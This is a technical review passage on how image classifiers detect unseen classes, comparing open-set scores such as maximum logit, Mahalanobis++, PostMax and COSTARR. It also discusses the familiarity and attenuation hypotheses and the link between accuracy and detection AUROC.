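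Cats and dogs were the hardest classes to imitate. ImageNet has many breeds of dog, so the network may have learned more detailed features for them. A simpler explanation is that a doglike pattern may raise the logits of several breeds at once, so that softmax splits the probability between them. A low probability for each breed would then not rule out a high total probability for dogs.

Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the ImageNet network with the fooling images as an extra class. When they evolved new images to fool it, its median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the same kind of generator into the extra class. It had apparently learned the generator's style, which would not help it reject a real object of an unseen class. On handwritten digits, even 15 rounds of retraining did not prevent new fooling images.

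### What newer networks change

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, repeated the search for sufficient pixels on 15 ImageNet networks, including some with around a billion parameters. Their method hides different parts of an image, ranks the pixels by their effect on the label, and restores them in that order until the original label returns. The average share of the image needed was:

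| Network family | Share of the image |
|---|---|
| Inception | 23–25% |
| ResNet-152 | 13–14% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 10–16% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 5–8% |
| EVA | 5–7% |

Newer and larger networks can also label an image from a small part of it, and some need less than the older ones. Kelly and colleagues suggest that this may be a sign of overfitting, or may reflect how well a network copes with masked images. The second explanation fits the two families at the bottom of the table, since both usually begin training by predicting hidden parts of images. A network that can infer a cat's body from its ear might need few pixels because it has learned more about cats.

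The size of a pixel subset also depends on the search used to find it. Carter and colleagues kept Inception v3 at 90% confidence with about 9% of the pixels, while Kelly and colleagues needed 24% just to recover the model's label. Carter and colleagues also found smaller subsets for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, whereas Kelly and colleagues found slightly larger ones.

Attribution maps have not become more dependable. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks, one convolutional and seven of various transformer designs. For each network, they ranked the methods by how often the map's highest point fell inside a box around the object. The average correlation between these rankings was only 0.35. For example, Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the box 98% of the time on a ResNet-50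 but only 55% of the time on one of the newer transformers, slightly less often than a random point would.

No method placed more than 60% of its map within the object's exact outline. The rest of the map may still be correct, since a network might really use the background. In another test, which hid some of the pixels, the correlation between their attribution and the change in output was close to zero for every method. Each trial hid only 224 of about 50,000 pixels, so the test may have been too weak to detect a difference.

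*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) also warns that the results of such tests depend on how many pixels researchers replace at a time, what they replace them with, and which class's confidence they measure. The softmax argument applies to any classifier that ends in a softmax, including current transformers. The evidence for feature leakage in transformers is weaker, because Shah and colleagues demonstrated it only on ResNets and simple fully connected networks.

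### How much weight each kind of evidence can bear

A map that covers the whole object is weak evidence that the classifier recognises the class. At a minimum, the map should change when the network's weights are randomised, a check that guided backpropagation fails. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient. The map should also change with the class it explains. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) points out that a map that hardly changes between classes may show little more than the edges in the image. Even a map that passes both checks could result from feature leakage.

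A saliency map that highlights a small detail is better evidence if changing that detail also changes the prediction, as in the experiments that swapped parts of birds. Even then, the evidence shows only what the network used to choose between two classes, not everything it has learned about them.

Sufficient subsets and fooling images are stronger evidence than saliency maps against a strict recognition account, because the network's output shows that it can be confident without most of the object. But they are worst cases found by search, so they can't be used to estimate how often a network would accept a real unseen class. Removing a shared feature and measuring each logit would be a more direct test. This would be easiest on a dataset built like BlockMNIST, where researchers can decide in advance what the classes share.

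## How open-set scores read the final layer

The most common open-set scores need no further training. They use only the second-to-last layer's features and the last layer's weights, so they can detect an unseen class only through patterns that those features respond to.

### Three scores

Let f_j be the value of feature j for an image, and w_kj the weight of that feature for class k. Apart from a constant for each class, the logit of class k is:

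z_k = Σ_j w_kj f_j

Each term w_kj f_j is the contribution of one feature to the logit. The maximum softmax score and the maximum logit score both use these logits:

S_softmax = max_k [e^(z_k) / Σ_i e^(z_i)]

S_logit = max_k z_k

The Mahalanobis score ignores the logits and measures how far the whole list of features, f, lies from the nearest class average:

S_Mahalanobis = −min_k (f − μ_k)ᵀ V⁻¹ (f − μ_k)

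Here μ_k is the average feature vector for training images of class k. The matrix V records how much the features vary around their class averages, and how they vary together. V makes a deviation count for more in a feature that normally varies little. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) explains that the score models each class as a Gaussian distribution, with the same shape for every class. This amounts to fitting a simple generative classifier to the features of a discriminative one. For all three scores, a higher value means that the image is more likely to belong to a known class.

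A small network that classifies cats, dogs and trucks might have these weights:

| Class | Fur | Pointed ears | Long muzzle | Wheels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Dog | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Truck | −4 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

Suppose the known image is a cat with a slightly long muzzle, and its feature values are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. Its cat logit is 2 + 2 − 0.5 = 3.5. The unseen image is an owl whose ear tufts activate only the feature for pointed ears, so its cat logit is 2.

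For the Mahalanobis score, suppose the average cat has features 1, 1, 0 and 0, and every feature varies independently with a variance of 0.25. The known cat differs from the average cat by 0.5 in the muzzle, which gives a squared distance of 0.5² / 0.25 = 1. The owl differs from it by 1 because it lacks fur, which gives 1² / 0.25 = 4. With typical features for dogs and trucks, the owl is farther from both classes than from cats.

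| Image | Cat logit | Dog logit | Truck logit | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3.5 | 2 | −5.5 | 0.82 | 3.5 | −1 |
| Owl | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0.91 | 2 | −4 |

The maximum softmax score ranks the owl above the cat, because the owl's ear tufts count against both other classes, while the cat's muzzle makes it look a little like a dog. The other two scores rank the cat first. None of the three scores uses the owl's beak or feathers, since the network has no feature for either. The owl has a lower maximum logit only because it has no fur.

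Vaze and colleagues recommend the maximum logit because softmax removes much of the information about how large the features are. They tracked the feature norm (the length of the vector f) while a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. Known and unseen classes started with similar norms, but the norms of known classes grew much more. Their explanation is that once the network classifies an image correctly, larger features widen the gaps between the logits and lower the loss. On difficult training images, smaller features limit the loss from a confident mistake. They expect the network to respond similarly to unseen classes.

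Scoring images by the maximum logit instead of the maximum softmax probability raised the AUROC on all six small benchmarks, by between 0.003 and 0.035. The feature norm alone also worked well as a score in the network that was tracked.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis is that the maximum logit works mainly because objects from unseen classes lack familiar features, not because the network detects anything new in them. This is exactly what happens with the owl in the toy network, but that network has only four features, and a real one might respond to new objects in other ways.

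Their first evidence is a count of active features. They trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. Images of known classes had about 10 features with a value above 1, while images of unseen classes had about 6. The count was also lower for unseen classes at every other threshold except the lowest. It does not show whether the missing features respond to the object or to its background.

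To test whether a classifier's features depend on the object, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with hand-outlined objects. They trained a classifier on eight classes, including birds, boats and dogs, and held out seven others, including cats, cars and sofas, as unseen. They copied each image of a known class and strongly blurred the object while leaving the background sharp. If a feature changes between the two versions, it must depend at least partly on the object, but an unchanged feature might still respond to the object's outline, which the blurring left intact.

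For each feature j and class k, they averaged the change over the images of that class:

OO(j, k) = average of (f_j − f̃_j)

Here f̃_j is the feature's value on the blurred copy. If the average is above 0.02, they call the feature a presence feature for that class, because it is more active when the object is visible. If the average is below −0.02, they call it an absence feature, because it becomes more active when the object disappears. Anything in between is neutral. The sign of the feature's weight then gives four types:

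| Type | Feature when the object is blurred | Weight for the class | Effect on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Falls | Positive | Lowers it |
| Negative absence | Rises | Negative | Lowers it |
| Positive absence | Rises | Positive | Raises it |
| Negative presence | Falls | Negative | Raises it |

The familiarity hypothesis predicts that an unseen object has much the same effect as blurring a known one. Most of the drop in the maximum logit should therefore come from positive presence and negative absence features. Dietterich and Guyer tested this by subtracting each feature's contribution on an unseen image from its average contribution on known images of the class that the network chose. For the unseen image with the lowest maximum logit, the four types lowered the logit by these amounts:

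| Type | Drop in the logit |
|---|---|
| Positive presence | 6.232 |
| Negative absence | 1.114 |
| Negative presence | 0.130 |
| Positive absence | 0.050 |

Missing positive features account for 83% of this total. This image was the easiest of the 857 unseen images to reject, but positive presence features also explained nearly all the differences in scores across the full set. In the images with the highest maximum logits, these features contributed more than they did on an average image of the known class. Detection accuracy also closely followed the size of these features' effect.

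The breakdown leaves out neutral features. A wheel detector would probably be neutral for boats, since boats rarely activate it. If the network labelled an unseen car as a boat, the wheels might lower the boat logit, but none of the four totals would include this drop. The experiment shows that missing familiar features matter a great deal, but it may therefore undercount the influence of unexpected ones.

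Dietterich and Guyer tested DICE, which sets 90% of the last-layer weights to zero, including all the negative ones, and uses the sum in the softmax denominator as its score. On four of five datasets, its AUROC was within 0.02 of the maximum logit's. This is partial evidence that unexpected features don't reveal unseen classes mostly by lowering logits through negative weights. If they did, removing those weights should have reduced AUROC more.

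The hypothesis also predicts that hiding part of a known object should make the network mistake it for something new. With sharp images of both known and unseen classes, the PASCAL network had an AUROC of 0.671. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects but not the unseen ones, the AUROC fell to 0.540, close to guessing. The drop fits the prediction but is not strong evidence for the hypothesis, because a score that responded to novelty might also have reacted to the unusual blurred patches.

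They expect the opposite error when a photograph contains both a known and an unseen object. The known object activates its usual features, so the maximum logit stays high and the system accepts the image. They suggest locating the objects first and scoring each separately. Open-set scores are also vulnerable to deliberate tampering. In *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) found that small adversarial changes to an image can raise or lower its familiarity score.

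### Measuring distance instead

Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that the maximum logit would work better than the Mahalanobis score. The Mahalanobis score gives each feature the same importance for every class, based on how the features vary over the training set. The maximum logit uses weights that training has fitted to each class separately. They compared the scores on five datasets, with these AUROCs:

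| Dataset | Known / unseen classes | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 0.878 | 0.883 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 / 10 | 0.726 | 0.757 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette | 6 / 4 | 0.784 | 0.814 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, easy unseen classes | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.785 | 0.818 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, hard unseen classes | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.718 | 0.732 | 0.515 |

The Mahalanobis score did far worse on every dataset, and on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, it did worse than guessing. Even with better features from training with auxiliary classes, its AUROC on CIFAR-100 reached only 0.588, while the maximum logit's rose to 0.886.

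Dietterich and Guyer's prediction does not hold in general. Müller and Hein tested 44 newer ImageNet classifiers on five collections of outliers. They set each score's threshold to accept 95% of known images, then measured the share of outliers it also accepted. That share averaged 49.0% for the maximum logit and 42.5% for the Mahalanobis score, which did better on 36 of the 44 networks.

Müller and Hein also found a reason why the Mahalanobis score sometimes fails. If the features of a class really formed a Gaussian cloud in about a thousand dimensions, images of that class would have nearly equal feature norms. But in many networks the norms vary widely, both within and between classes. An image with a small norm then tends to lie close to some class average, whether or not it belongs to a known class.

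The Mahalanobis score often accepts plain black or single-colour images because they activate few features. In a set of 17 tests with simple artificial images like these, it failed 5 tests on one network, 10 on another and 14 on a third. A test counted as failed if the score accepted at least 10% of the images.

Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides each list of features by its norm before computing averages or distances. With this change, the three networks passed all 17 tests. Across the 44 networks, the average share of accepted outliers fell to 34.9%, and Mahalanobis++ beat the maximum logit on every network. Small feature norms may also explain part of Dietterich and Guyer's poor results, since unseen classes had small norms in the CIFAR-10 networks they discuss.

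The maximum logit does better on unseen classes that resemble the known ones. One of the five collections contains only such classes. On the three networks that Müller and Hein report in detail, the maximum logit accepted 51%, 53% and 67% of these images, while the ordinary Mahalanobis score accepted 54%, 81% and 73%. Mahalanobis++ accepted 47%, 62% and 63%, fewer than the maximum logit on two of the three networks.

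The distance that Mahalanobis++ measures increases when a feature is unusually active or unusually inactive. The method's success therefore suggests that the second-to-last layer contains signs of an unseen class besides missing features, even if missing features are the main sign in the maximum logit. Neither score can reflect a pattern that no feature detects.

### The maximum logit as a comparison

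The maximum logit is a puzzling choice of score, because adding the same constant to all of an image's logits doesn't change the cross-entropy loss. A network could in principle give every unseen image a high maximum logit without increasing its training loss.

Weight decay removes most of this freedom in the last layer by driving the sum of each feature's weights towards zero, as Kunin and colleagues showed. Dietterich and Guyer found that these sums were almost exactly zero in the PASCAL network. They attribute this to small starting weights and weight decay.

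With K classes, and still leaving aside the constants, the average logit for any image is then:

(1/K) Σ_k z_k = Σ_j f_j × (1/K) Σ_k w_kj ≈ 0

Subtracting zero changes nothing, so the largest logit, z_m, is:

z_m ≈ z_m − (1/K) Σ_k z_k = (1/K) Σ_k (z_m − z_k)

The right-hand side is the average gap between the top class's logit and every class's logit, including its own. In the toy network, the weights in each column sum to zero. The cat's logits are 3.5, 2 and −5.5, so the gaps are 0, 1.5 and 9, and their average is 3.5, the same as the maximum logit.

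So the maximum logit measures how far the top class scores above the average known class. This is an inference from the mathematics of softmax and the weights that Dietterich and Guyer observed. They don't report it themselves, but they do note that a weight's sign shows whether a feature raises or lowers a class relative to the others. The inference implies that their familiar features are largely those that favour one known class over the rest.

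If each feature's weights sum to zero across the known classes, this limits what the maximum logit can detect, because a feature with the same weight for every class must have a weight of zero. For example, cats, dogs and trucks all usually stand on the ground, so a feature for contact with the ground would not separate them. Its absence from a photograph of a flying owl would therefore not directly lower the maximum logit.

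A missing shared feature can still lower the score indirectly if features that separate the classes disappear with it. This probably happened when Long and colleagues' dog-breed network rejected images without dogs. The inference also depends on enough weight decay, without which the maximum logit can include an arbitrary amount that varies from image to image. The constants in the logits do not cause this problem, because they add the same amount to every image's average logit.

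The comparison also explains when the maximum logit and maximum softmax disagree. With two classes and weights that sum to zero, the logits are z and −z, where z is the larger. The maximum softmax is then 1 / (1 + e^(−2z)), which increases with z, so both scores rank images in the same order. With more classes, the maximum softmax depends mostly on the gap between the top two logits, while the maximum logit gives equal weight to the gaps between the top logit and each of the others. The cat's top logit is close to its dog logit but far above its truck logit, so only the maximum logit ranks the cat above the owl.

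### Do unseen classes have smaller or larger feature norms?

Vaze and colleagues argue for the maximum logit on the assumption that unseen classes have smaller feature norms than known ones. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018) had already observed that they often do. *DAVIS* (2026) also reports that most features have a higher average, higher maximum and larger spread on images like those in training than on outliers. Its explanation is that training makes the network respond strongly to known classes, while other images produce weaker and more even responses.

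*Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* (Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues) found the opposite in large networks trained on ImageNet. In one example, using a large vision transformer, images that belonged to a single ImageNet class had an average feature norm of 3.48. Images from five other collections that the network wrongly assigned to that class had averages between 5.26 and 5.92. These images strongly activated features that were barely active on images that did belong to the class.

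Their PostMax score therefore divides the largest logit by the feature norm:

S_PostMax = Ψ(max_k z_k / ‖f‖)

The function Ψ, a curve fitted to correctly classified training images, turns the ratio into a probability. It never falls as the ratio rises, so it has little effect on how the score ranks images. The ratio averaged 2.64 for correctly classified images and between 1.49 and 1.84 for the other groups. Multiplying each average ratio by the matching average norm gives logits of roughly 9 for the correctly classified images and 8 to 10 for the others, so the maximum logit alone would hardly have separated them.

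A larger feature norm raises the maximum logit, while PostMax divides by the norm and keeps only the features' direction. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) groups both scores as "magnitude-aware" and describes unseen classes as having smaller norms. *SmoothOperator* (2026) instead justifies this division by saying that unseen classes tend to have larger norms in large-scale models.

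Cruz and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the training data and the loss, since most reports of smaller norms come from datasets with about ten classes. A network with 1,000 classes has features for many more patterns, so an unseen object has more chances to activate some of them. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Müller and Hein found that many outliers had comparatively small norms in a SwinV2 transformer trained on ImageNet. They conclude that outliers do not have smaller norms as a general rule.

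Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, argue that unseen images do not have consistently smaller or larger norms than images of known classes. Norms vary greatly between known classes, so some classes have smaller norms than typical unseen images and others have larger ones. A comparison within one class can therefore give a different answer from an average over all classes.

The PostMax results suggest that whether unseen images have smaller norms than known images also depends on the network and the unseen classes. PostMax divides by the norm, so if unseen images had smaller norms, it would usually raise their scores relative to known images and make detection worse. On NINCO, a set of images that researchers checked to exclude ImageNet classes, PostMax had a higher AUROC than the maximum logit on four large networks, by 0.044 to 0.086, but its AUROC was 0.007 lower on a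 ResNet-50. On plant images from iNaturalist, PostMax did better on the ResNet-50 too, with an AUROC of 0.882 against 0.804.

The feature norm is therefore an unreliable sign of an unseen class unless researchers have checked it on the specific network. The results also limit the familiarity hypothesis. Unseen images had fewer active features in the CIFAR-10 networks, but in some large networks they activated features that are normally inactive for the predicted class. If the predicted class gives those features little weight, they barely affect its logit.

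### Features that the weights suppress

Rabinowitz and colleagues hypothesize that small last-layer weights hide unexpected features that could reveal an unseen class. They call this the attenuation hypothesis. For any one class, many last-layer weights are close to zero, which helps ordinary classification by stopping features that matter for other classes from disturbing the logit. In the networks they examined, every feature had a high weight for at least one class and a weight near zero for others, and near-zero weights were the most common.

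Suppose the toy network gave wheels a weight of 0 for cats instead of −1. A toy cat on wheels, with fur and pointed ears, would then have a cat logit of 4, the same as a real cat. The network would detect the wheels, but they would not change the cat logit. The owl's beak is different because the network has no feature for it.

COSTARR, the score that Rabinowitz and colleagues propose, uses the features both before and after the weights act on them:

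- For each training image that the network classifies correctly, it lists the features f_j, followed by their contributions to the logit of the correct class, w_kj f_j. It averages these joined lists over each class to get a typical pattern, c̄_k.
- For a new image, it finds the class m with the largest logit and makes the same kind of joined list, c, using the weights of that class.
- It measures the similarity between the new list and the typical pattern for class m by the angle between them.
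- It multiplies this similarity by the largest logit, which it has rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The smallest and largest logits among correctly classified training images set the two ends of the scale.

With λ for the rescaled logit, the score is:

S_COSTARR = λ × ½ [1 + (c · c̄_m) / (‖c‖ ‖c̄_m‖)]

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction. For the toy cat on wheels, compared with an average cat, the cosine is 1 for the contributions alone, 0.82 for the features alone and 0.95 for the joined lists, so the wheels lower the joined score slightly.

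Rabinowitz and colleagues interpret the score as an approximate probability that the image belongs to a known class and has the right label. This relies on the loose assumption that a rescaled logit can be treated as a probability. A wrong ranking would matter more in practice than a wrong probability, since an open-set system only needs to compare the score with a threshold.

Their main illustration uses class 389 of ImageNet and Hiera-H, a large vision transformer. Images of this class had an average logit of 8.96. The NINCO images that the network most confidently assigned to the class had an average of 8.14, so the logits were hard to tell apart. The average COSTARR scores were 0.647 and 0.369. One class cannot show how often this happens, but their tests on five ImageNet networks point the same way. With NINCO as the unseen images, the AUROCs were:

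| Network | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | PostMax | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.768 | 0.729 | 0.722 | 0.816 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.799 | 0.765 | 0.817 | 0.863 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.831 | 0.820 | 0.864 | 0.875 |
| ViT-H | 0.828 | 0.786 | 0.857 | 0.896 |
| Hiera-H | 0.835 | 0.786 | 0.872 | 0.907 |

COSTARR did best on all five networks. The maximum softmax beat the maximum logit on all five, whereas Vaze and colleagues and Dietterich and Guyer found the opposite. Larger feature norms for unseen images could explain the softmax's advantage here, because they can raise the maximum logit without widening its gap over the second-highest logit.

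Rabinowitz and colleagues' main test is closer to practical use. They chose a threshold using one set of known and unseen images, then applied it to other images. The system was correct if it accepted a known image with the right label or rejected an unseen one. COSTARR had the highest accuracy for every combination of the five networks and four collections of unseen images. Its lead over PostMax ranged from 0.1 to 7 percentage points, and both extremes occurred on NINCO.

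To find out which parts of the score matter, they removed them one at a time. The next table gives results on NINCO for a measure that combines rejection with correct labelling, averaged over all thresholds:

| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXtV2-H | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostMax | 0.624 | 0.773 | 0.784 |
| Similarity of contributions only | 0.365 | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Similarity of features only | 0.681 | 0.773 | 0.809 |
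| Similarity of both, without the logit | 0.690 | 0.775 | 0.809 |
| Full COSTARR, with softmax instead of the logit | 0.693 | 0.778 | 0.807 |
| Full COSTARR | 0.699 | 0.782 | 0.812 |

The full score is best in each column, and Rabinowitz and colleagues take this as evidence that a good open-set score needs the features both before and after the weights act. But the differences are small for the two newer networks. On Hiera-H, the contributions alone gave most of the improvement over PostMax, although the weights had already suppressed many of the features. A logit is the sum of the contributions, so an unusual set of them can produce an ordinary logit. Comparing each contribution with its class average recovers information that the sum loses.

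The ResNet-50 results support the attenuation hypothesis more strongly, since adding the original features to the contributions raised the result from 0.365 to 0.690. But part of that rise may come from better labels, because the versions without the logit also chose the class by similarity. On ConvNeXtV2-H and Hiera-H, adding the original features raised the result by only 0.003 and 0.002.

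## Which unseen classes are rejected and which are accepted

Vaze and colleagues found that a classifier that is more accurate on its known classes is usually also better at rejecting unseen ones. This need not be true if a classifier learns mainly what separates its known classes. They trained a small convolutional network on the standard open-set benchmarks, such as MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet (a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes), using either ordinary cross-entropy or one of two versions of ARPL. ARPL is a specialised method that learns, for each class, a point in feature space that represents everything outside the class. Across the combinations of method and dataset, accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for the unseen ones had a correlation of 0.95.

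Part of this correlation probably reflects the datasets. Digits are easy to classify and new digits are easy to reject, while TinyImageNet is hard in both respects. A comparison within one dataset is more informative. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known and 180 unseen classes, Vaze and colleagues improved the training of a plain classifier step by step and scored images by the maximum logit:

| Training, each row adding to the last | Accuracy | AUROC |
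|---|---|---|
| 100 passes through the data | 64.3% | 0.696 |
| 200 passes, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 0.748 |
| Stronger augmentation | 79.8% | 0.766 |
| 600 passes | 82.5% | 0.782 |
| Learning-rate warm-up and label smoothing | 84.2% | 0.830 |
| Five networks combined | 85.3% | 0.840 |

Accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.93 across the settings tested, but AUROC also depended on other things. Warm-up and label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty, together raised AUROC by 0.048 while adding only 1.7 points of accuracy. The first improvement raised AUROC by about as much, 0.052, but added 13.4 points of accuracy.

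Given these results, specialised methods deserve less credit than they had received. The baseline that most papers quoted for TinyImageNet, an AUROC of 0.577, came from networks trained for only 30 passes over the data. With better training, a plain classifier using the maximum logit as its score beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks. When Vaze and colleagues gave the stronger version of ARPL the same improvements, its average AUROC was almost identical to the plain classifier's.

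They then tested ImageNet networks of several designs on two sets of 1,000 unseen classes. The correlation was 0.88 for the hard set, whose classes are close in meaning to the known ones, and 0.63 for the easy set. Within the ResNet family it was at least 0.99 for both sets.

A vision transformer did not fit the trend. Its developers had first trained it on a larger version of ImageNet that included the "unseen" classes, and then on the 1,000 known ones. Li and colleagues also found that, among 54 networks, those with this kind of pretraining had a much higher AUROC but barely higher accuracy. This exception fits the discrimination account, because the pretraining required features that separate the "unseen" classes from the known ones.

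### What calibration leaves out

Vaze and colleagues explain the trend partly through calibration, which means that a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. If ŷ is the predicted label and f(x) the probability that the classifier gives it, perfect calibration means:

P(ŷ = y | f(x) = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

In a well-calibrated classifier, for example, 70% of the images given a top probability of 0.7 are labelled correctly. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, so Vaze and colleagues expect networks with a lower test error to be better calibrated. They reason that such networks should also be better at detecting unseen classes, if low confidence is a sign of an unseen class.

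The last step does not follow from calibration alone, because calibration concerns only images from the known classes and does not limit the classifier's confidence on other images. In the earlier Gaussian example, the ideal classifier is perfectly calibrated but cannot detect an unseen class that differs only in the shared feature x₂. The calibration argument therefore also assumes that unseen images tend to look like difficult known ones. This is often true, but it depends on the images and the learned features, and better calibration cannot guarantee it.

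### Unseen classes chosen for their difficulty

Random splits of small datasets are a weak test of whether a network detects new classes. A network trained on airplanes, cars, ships and trucks might have to reject bees and porcupines, which differ from vehicles in almost every way, including background and colour. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) makes the same criticism of small benchmarks. In its tests on ImageNet, most methods did poorly on classes absent from training, especially in the harder conditions.

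Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark to control how closely the unseen classes resemble the known ones. Its parts measure resemblance in different ways:

- For birds, it uses 312 labelled attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. An unseen species is hard if its attributes closely match those of any known species.
- For aircraft, an easy unseen class comes from a manufacturer with no known class. The hardest ones belong to the same family as a known class, as the A330-200 and A330-300 do.
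- For cars, the hardest unseen classes share make, model and body type with a known class and differ only in year.
- For ImageNet, it adds up the distances from an unseen class to all 1,000 known classes in a tree of concepts, and takes the classes with the largest and smallest totals.

The table gives the AUROC of a ResNet-50 with the maximum logit and with ARPL. For birds and aircraft, the hard column also includes classes of medium difficulty.

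| Known classes | Maximum logit, easy | Maximum logit, hard | ARPL, easy | ARPL, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bird species | 0.883 | 0.793 | 0.835 | 0.755 |
| 50 aircraft variants | 0.907 | 0.823 | 0.870 | 0.777 |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 0.787 | 0.728 | 0.793 | 0.740 |

Resemblance to the known classes lowered the AUROC in every case. The number of unseen classes mattered much less. On ImageNet, going from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen unseen classes lowered the AUROC by about 0.006, while going from the easy set to the hard one lowered it by 0.05 to 0.06. The second figure may understate the effect of resemblance, because a class can count as "easy" based on its total distance to the known classes even if it is almost identical to one of them.

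### Later checks at large scale

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested whether the trend holds when only the training method changes. It applied 21 detectors to each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. The eight sets of outliers ranged from the hard ImageNet part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark to handwritten digits and artificial images.

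The AUROC, averaged over the detectors, rose with accuracy up to 76.2%, the level of the original ResNet-50, and then fell slightly. The rank correlation was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. Krumpl and colleagues found this pattern in every group of outliers, including the one that combines the hard ImageNet classes with NINCO. Most of the networks below 76.2% were trained adversarially, which lowers accuracy and also changes the logits in other ways, so accuracy may not have caused the rise.

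Other evidence suggests that the trend weakens among accurate networks. Li and colleagues found a nearly linear relation for weak and moderate networks, but much more variation above about 75% accuracy when the outliers were unseen ImageNet classes. Vaze and colleagues found that their own trend was less clear at very high accuracies. According to Krumpl and colleagues, Wang and colleagues reported a negative correlation in large-scale tests, but these covered a narrow group of models and were part of work on training with example outliers.

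Part of the trend has a simple cause that requires no new knowledge about unseen classes. If a is the accuracy, the AUROC splits into two parts:

AUROC = a × AUROC(correctly classified known images) + (1 − a) × AUROC(misclassified known images)

For the maximum softmax score, Krumpl and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.907 for separating correctly classified images from images of unseen classes, and 0.677 for separating misclassified images from them. Misclassified images usually get low confidence, so this score often fails to distinguish them from unseen ones. If both values stayed fixed while accuracy rose from 60% to 80%, the overall AUROC would rise from 0.815 to 0.861, although the network would be no better at detecting unseen classes. Changes in accuracy cannot fully explain why the overall AUROC rose and then fell, because the AUROC for correctly classified images alone did the same.

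### "Which label?" and "any label?"

Li and colleagues argue that classifier-based detectors have a flaw that better scores cannot fix. Scores computed from logits measure how uncertain the network is about which known label fits, but open-set recognition requires judging whether any known label fits.

A network can be uncertain about an image of known classes and confident about an image of an unseen class. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, such as a desk with a keyboard, a screen and a mouse, and networks are uncertain which of the known labels to give them. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as the known-class images and compared them with images of unseen ImageNet classes, logit-based scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6.

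A network can also be confident about an image that belongs to no known class. ImageNet networks were as confident about close-ups of striped textures as about images of known classes, and all the logit-based scores did little better than guessing at telling the two apart. Li and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a very small network, to tell cars from trucks. It labelled many dogs as trucks, and its confidence scores for them had almost the same distribution as those for real trucks.

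Classifiers often accept images from unseen classes. Li and colleagues set thresholds that accepted 95% of known images and measured what share of outliers the thresholds also accepted. With the maximum softmax score, a ResNet-50 accepted 77% of images from unseen ImageNet classes, 70% from iNaturalist and 66% of texture images. The average acceptance rate across 14 networks and these three collections was 66.5%.

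### What the features hold and what the score uses

Distance-based scores avoid the confusion over labels, but they depend on features that the network learned to assign labels. This may be why the Mahalanobis score barely detected dogs (AUROC 0.537) in the earlier experiment with airplanes, cats and trucks. Either the network had the same features for dogs and cats, or the features differed in ways the score missed. Li and colleagues favour the first explanation, but their plot shows only two dimensions of a much larger feature space, so it cannot rule out the second.

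They separated the two explanations in larger networks with what they call an oracle, a linear classifier trained on the features of images from both known and unseen classes, then tested on new images from both. A real detector has no access to unseen classes during training, so the oracle shows roughly how well a detector could do if it had that access. Li and colleagues treat the difference between the oracle's AUROC and 1 as an error that no score based on those features can remove. van den Bergh and colleagues likewise state that no method applied after training can separate known and unseen classes whose features overlap.

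For four ImageNet networks, two ResNets and two vision transformers, the oracle could not cleanly separate known images from the harder outliers. Even for a very large transformer pretrained on images from the internet, the remaining error on unseen ImageNet classes was above 5%. This is an estimate, not a strict limit, because the oracle can draw only flat boundaries, and a detector with curved boundaries might find differences that it misses.

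The rest of the Mahalanobis score's error comes from failing to use differences that the features do contain. Li and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce the features to between 32 and 256 directions along which known and unseen images together varied most, choosing the number that gave the best AUROC. This raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the score and the oracle.

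Extra directions do so much harm because random variation in them can hide the difference between classes. Suppose that 500 features vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that an unseen class differs from the known one only by a shift of 4 in a single feature. Distance from the known average has an AUROC of about 0.995 when measured on that feature alone, but only about 0.64 when measured on all 500.

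However, the best directions for detecting one set of outliers are not the best for another. When Li and colleagues chose the 32 directions in one of the transformers that suited unseen ImageNet classes, detection of those classes improved, but detection of textures and iNaturalist images worsened.

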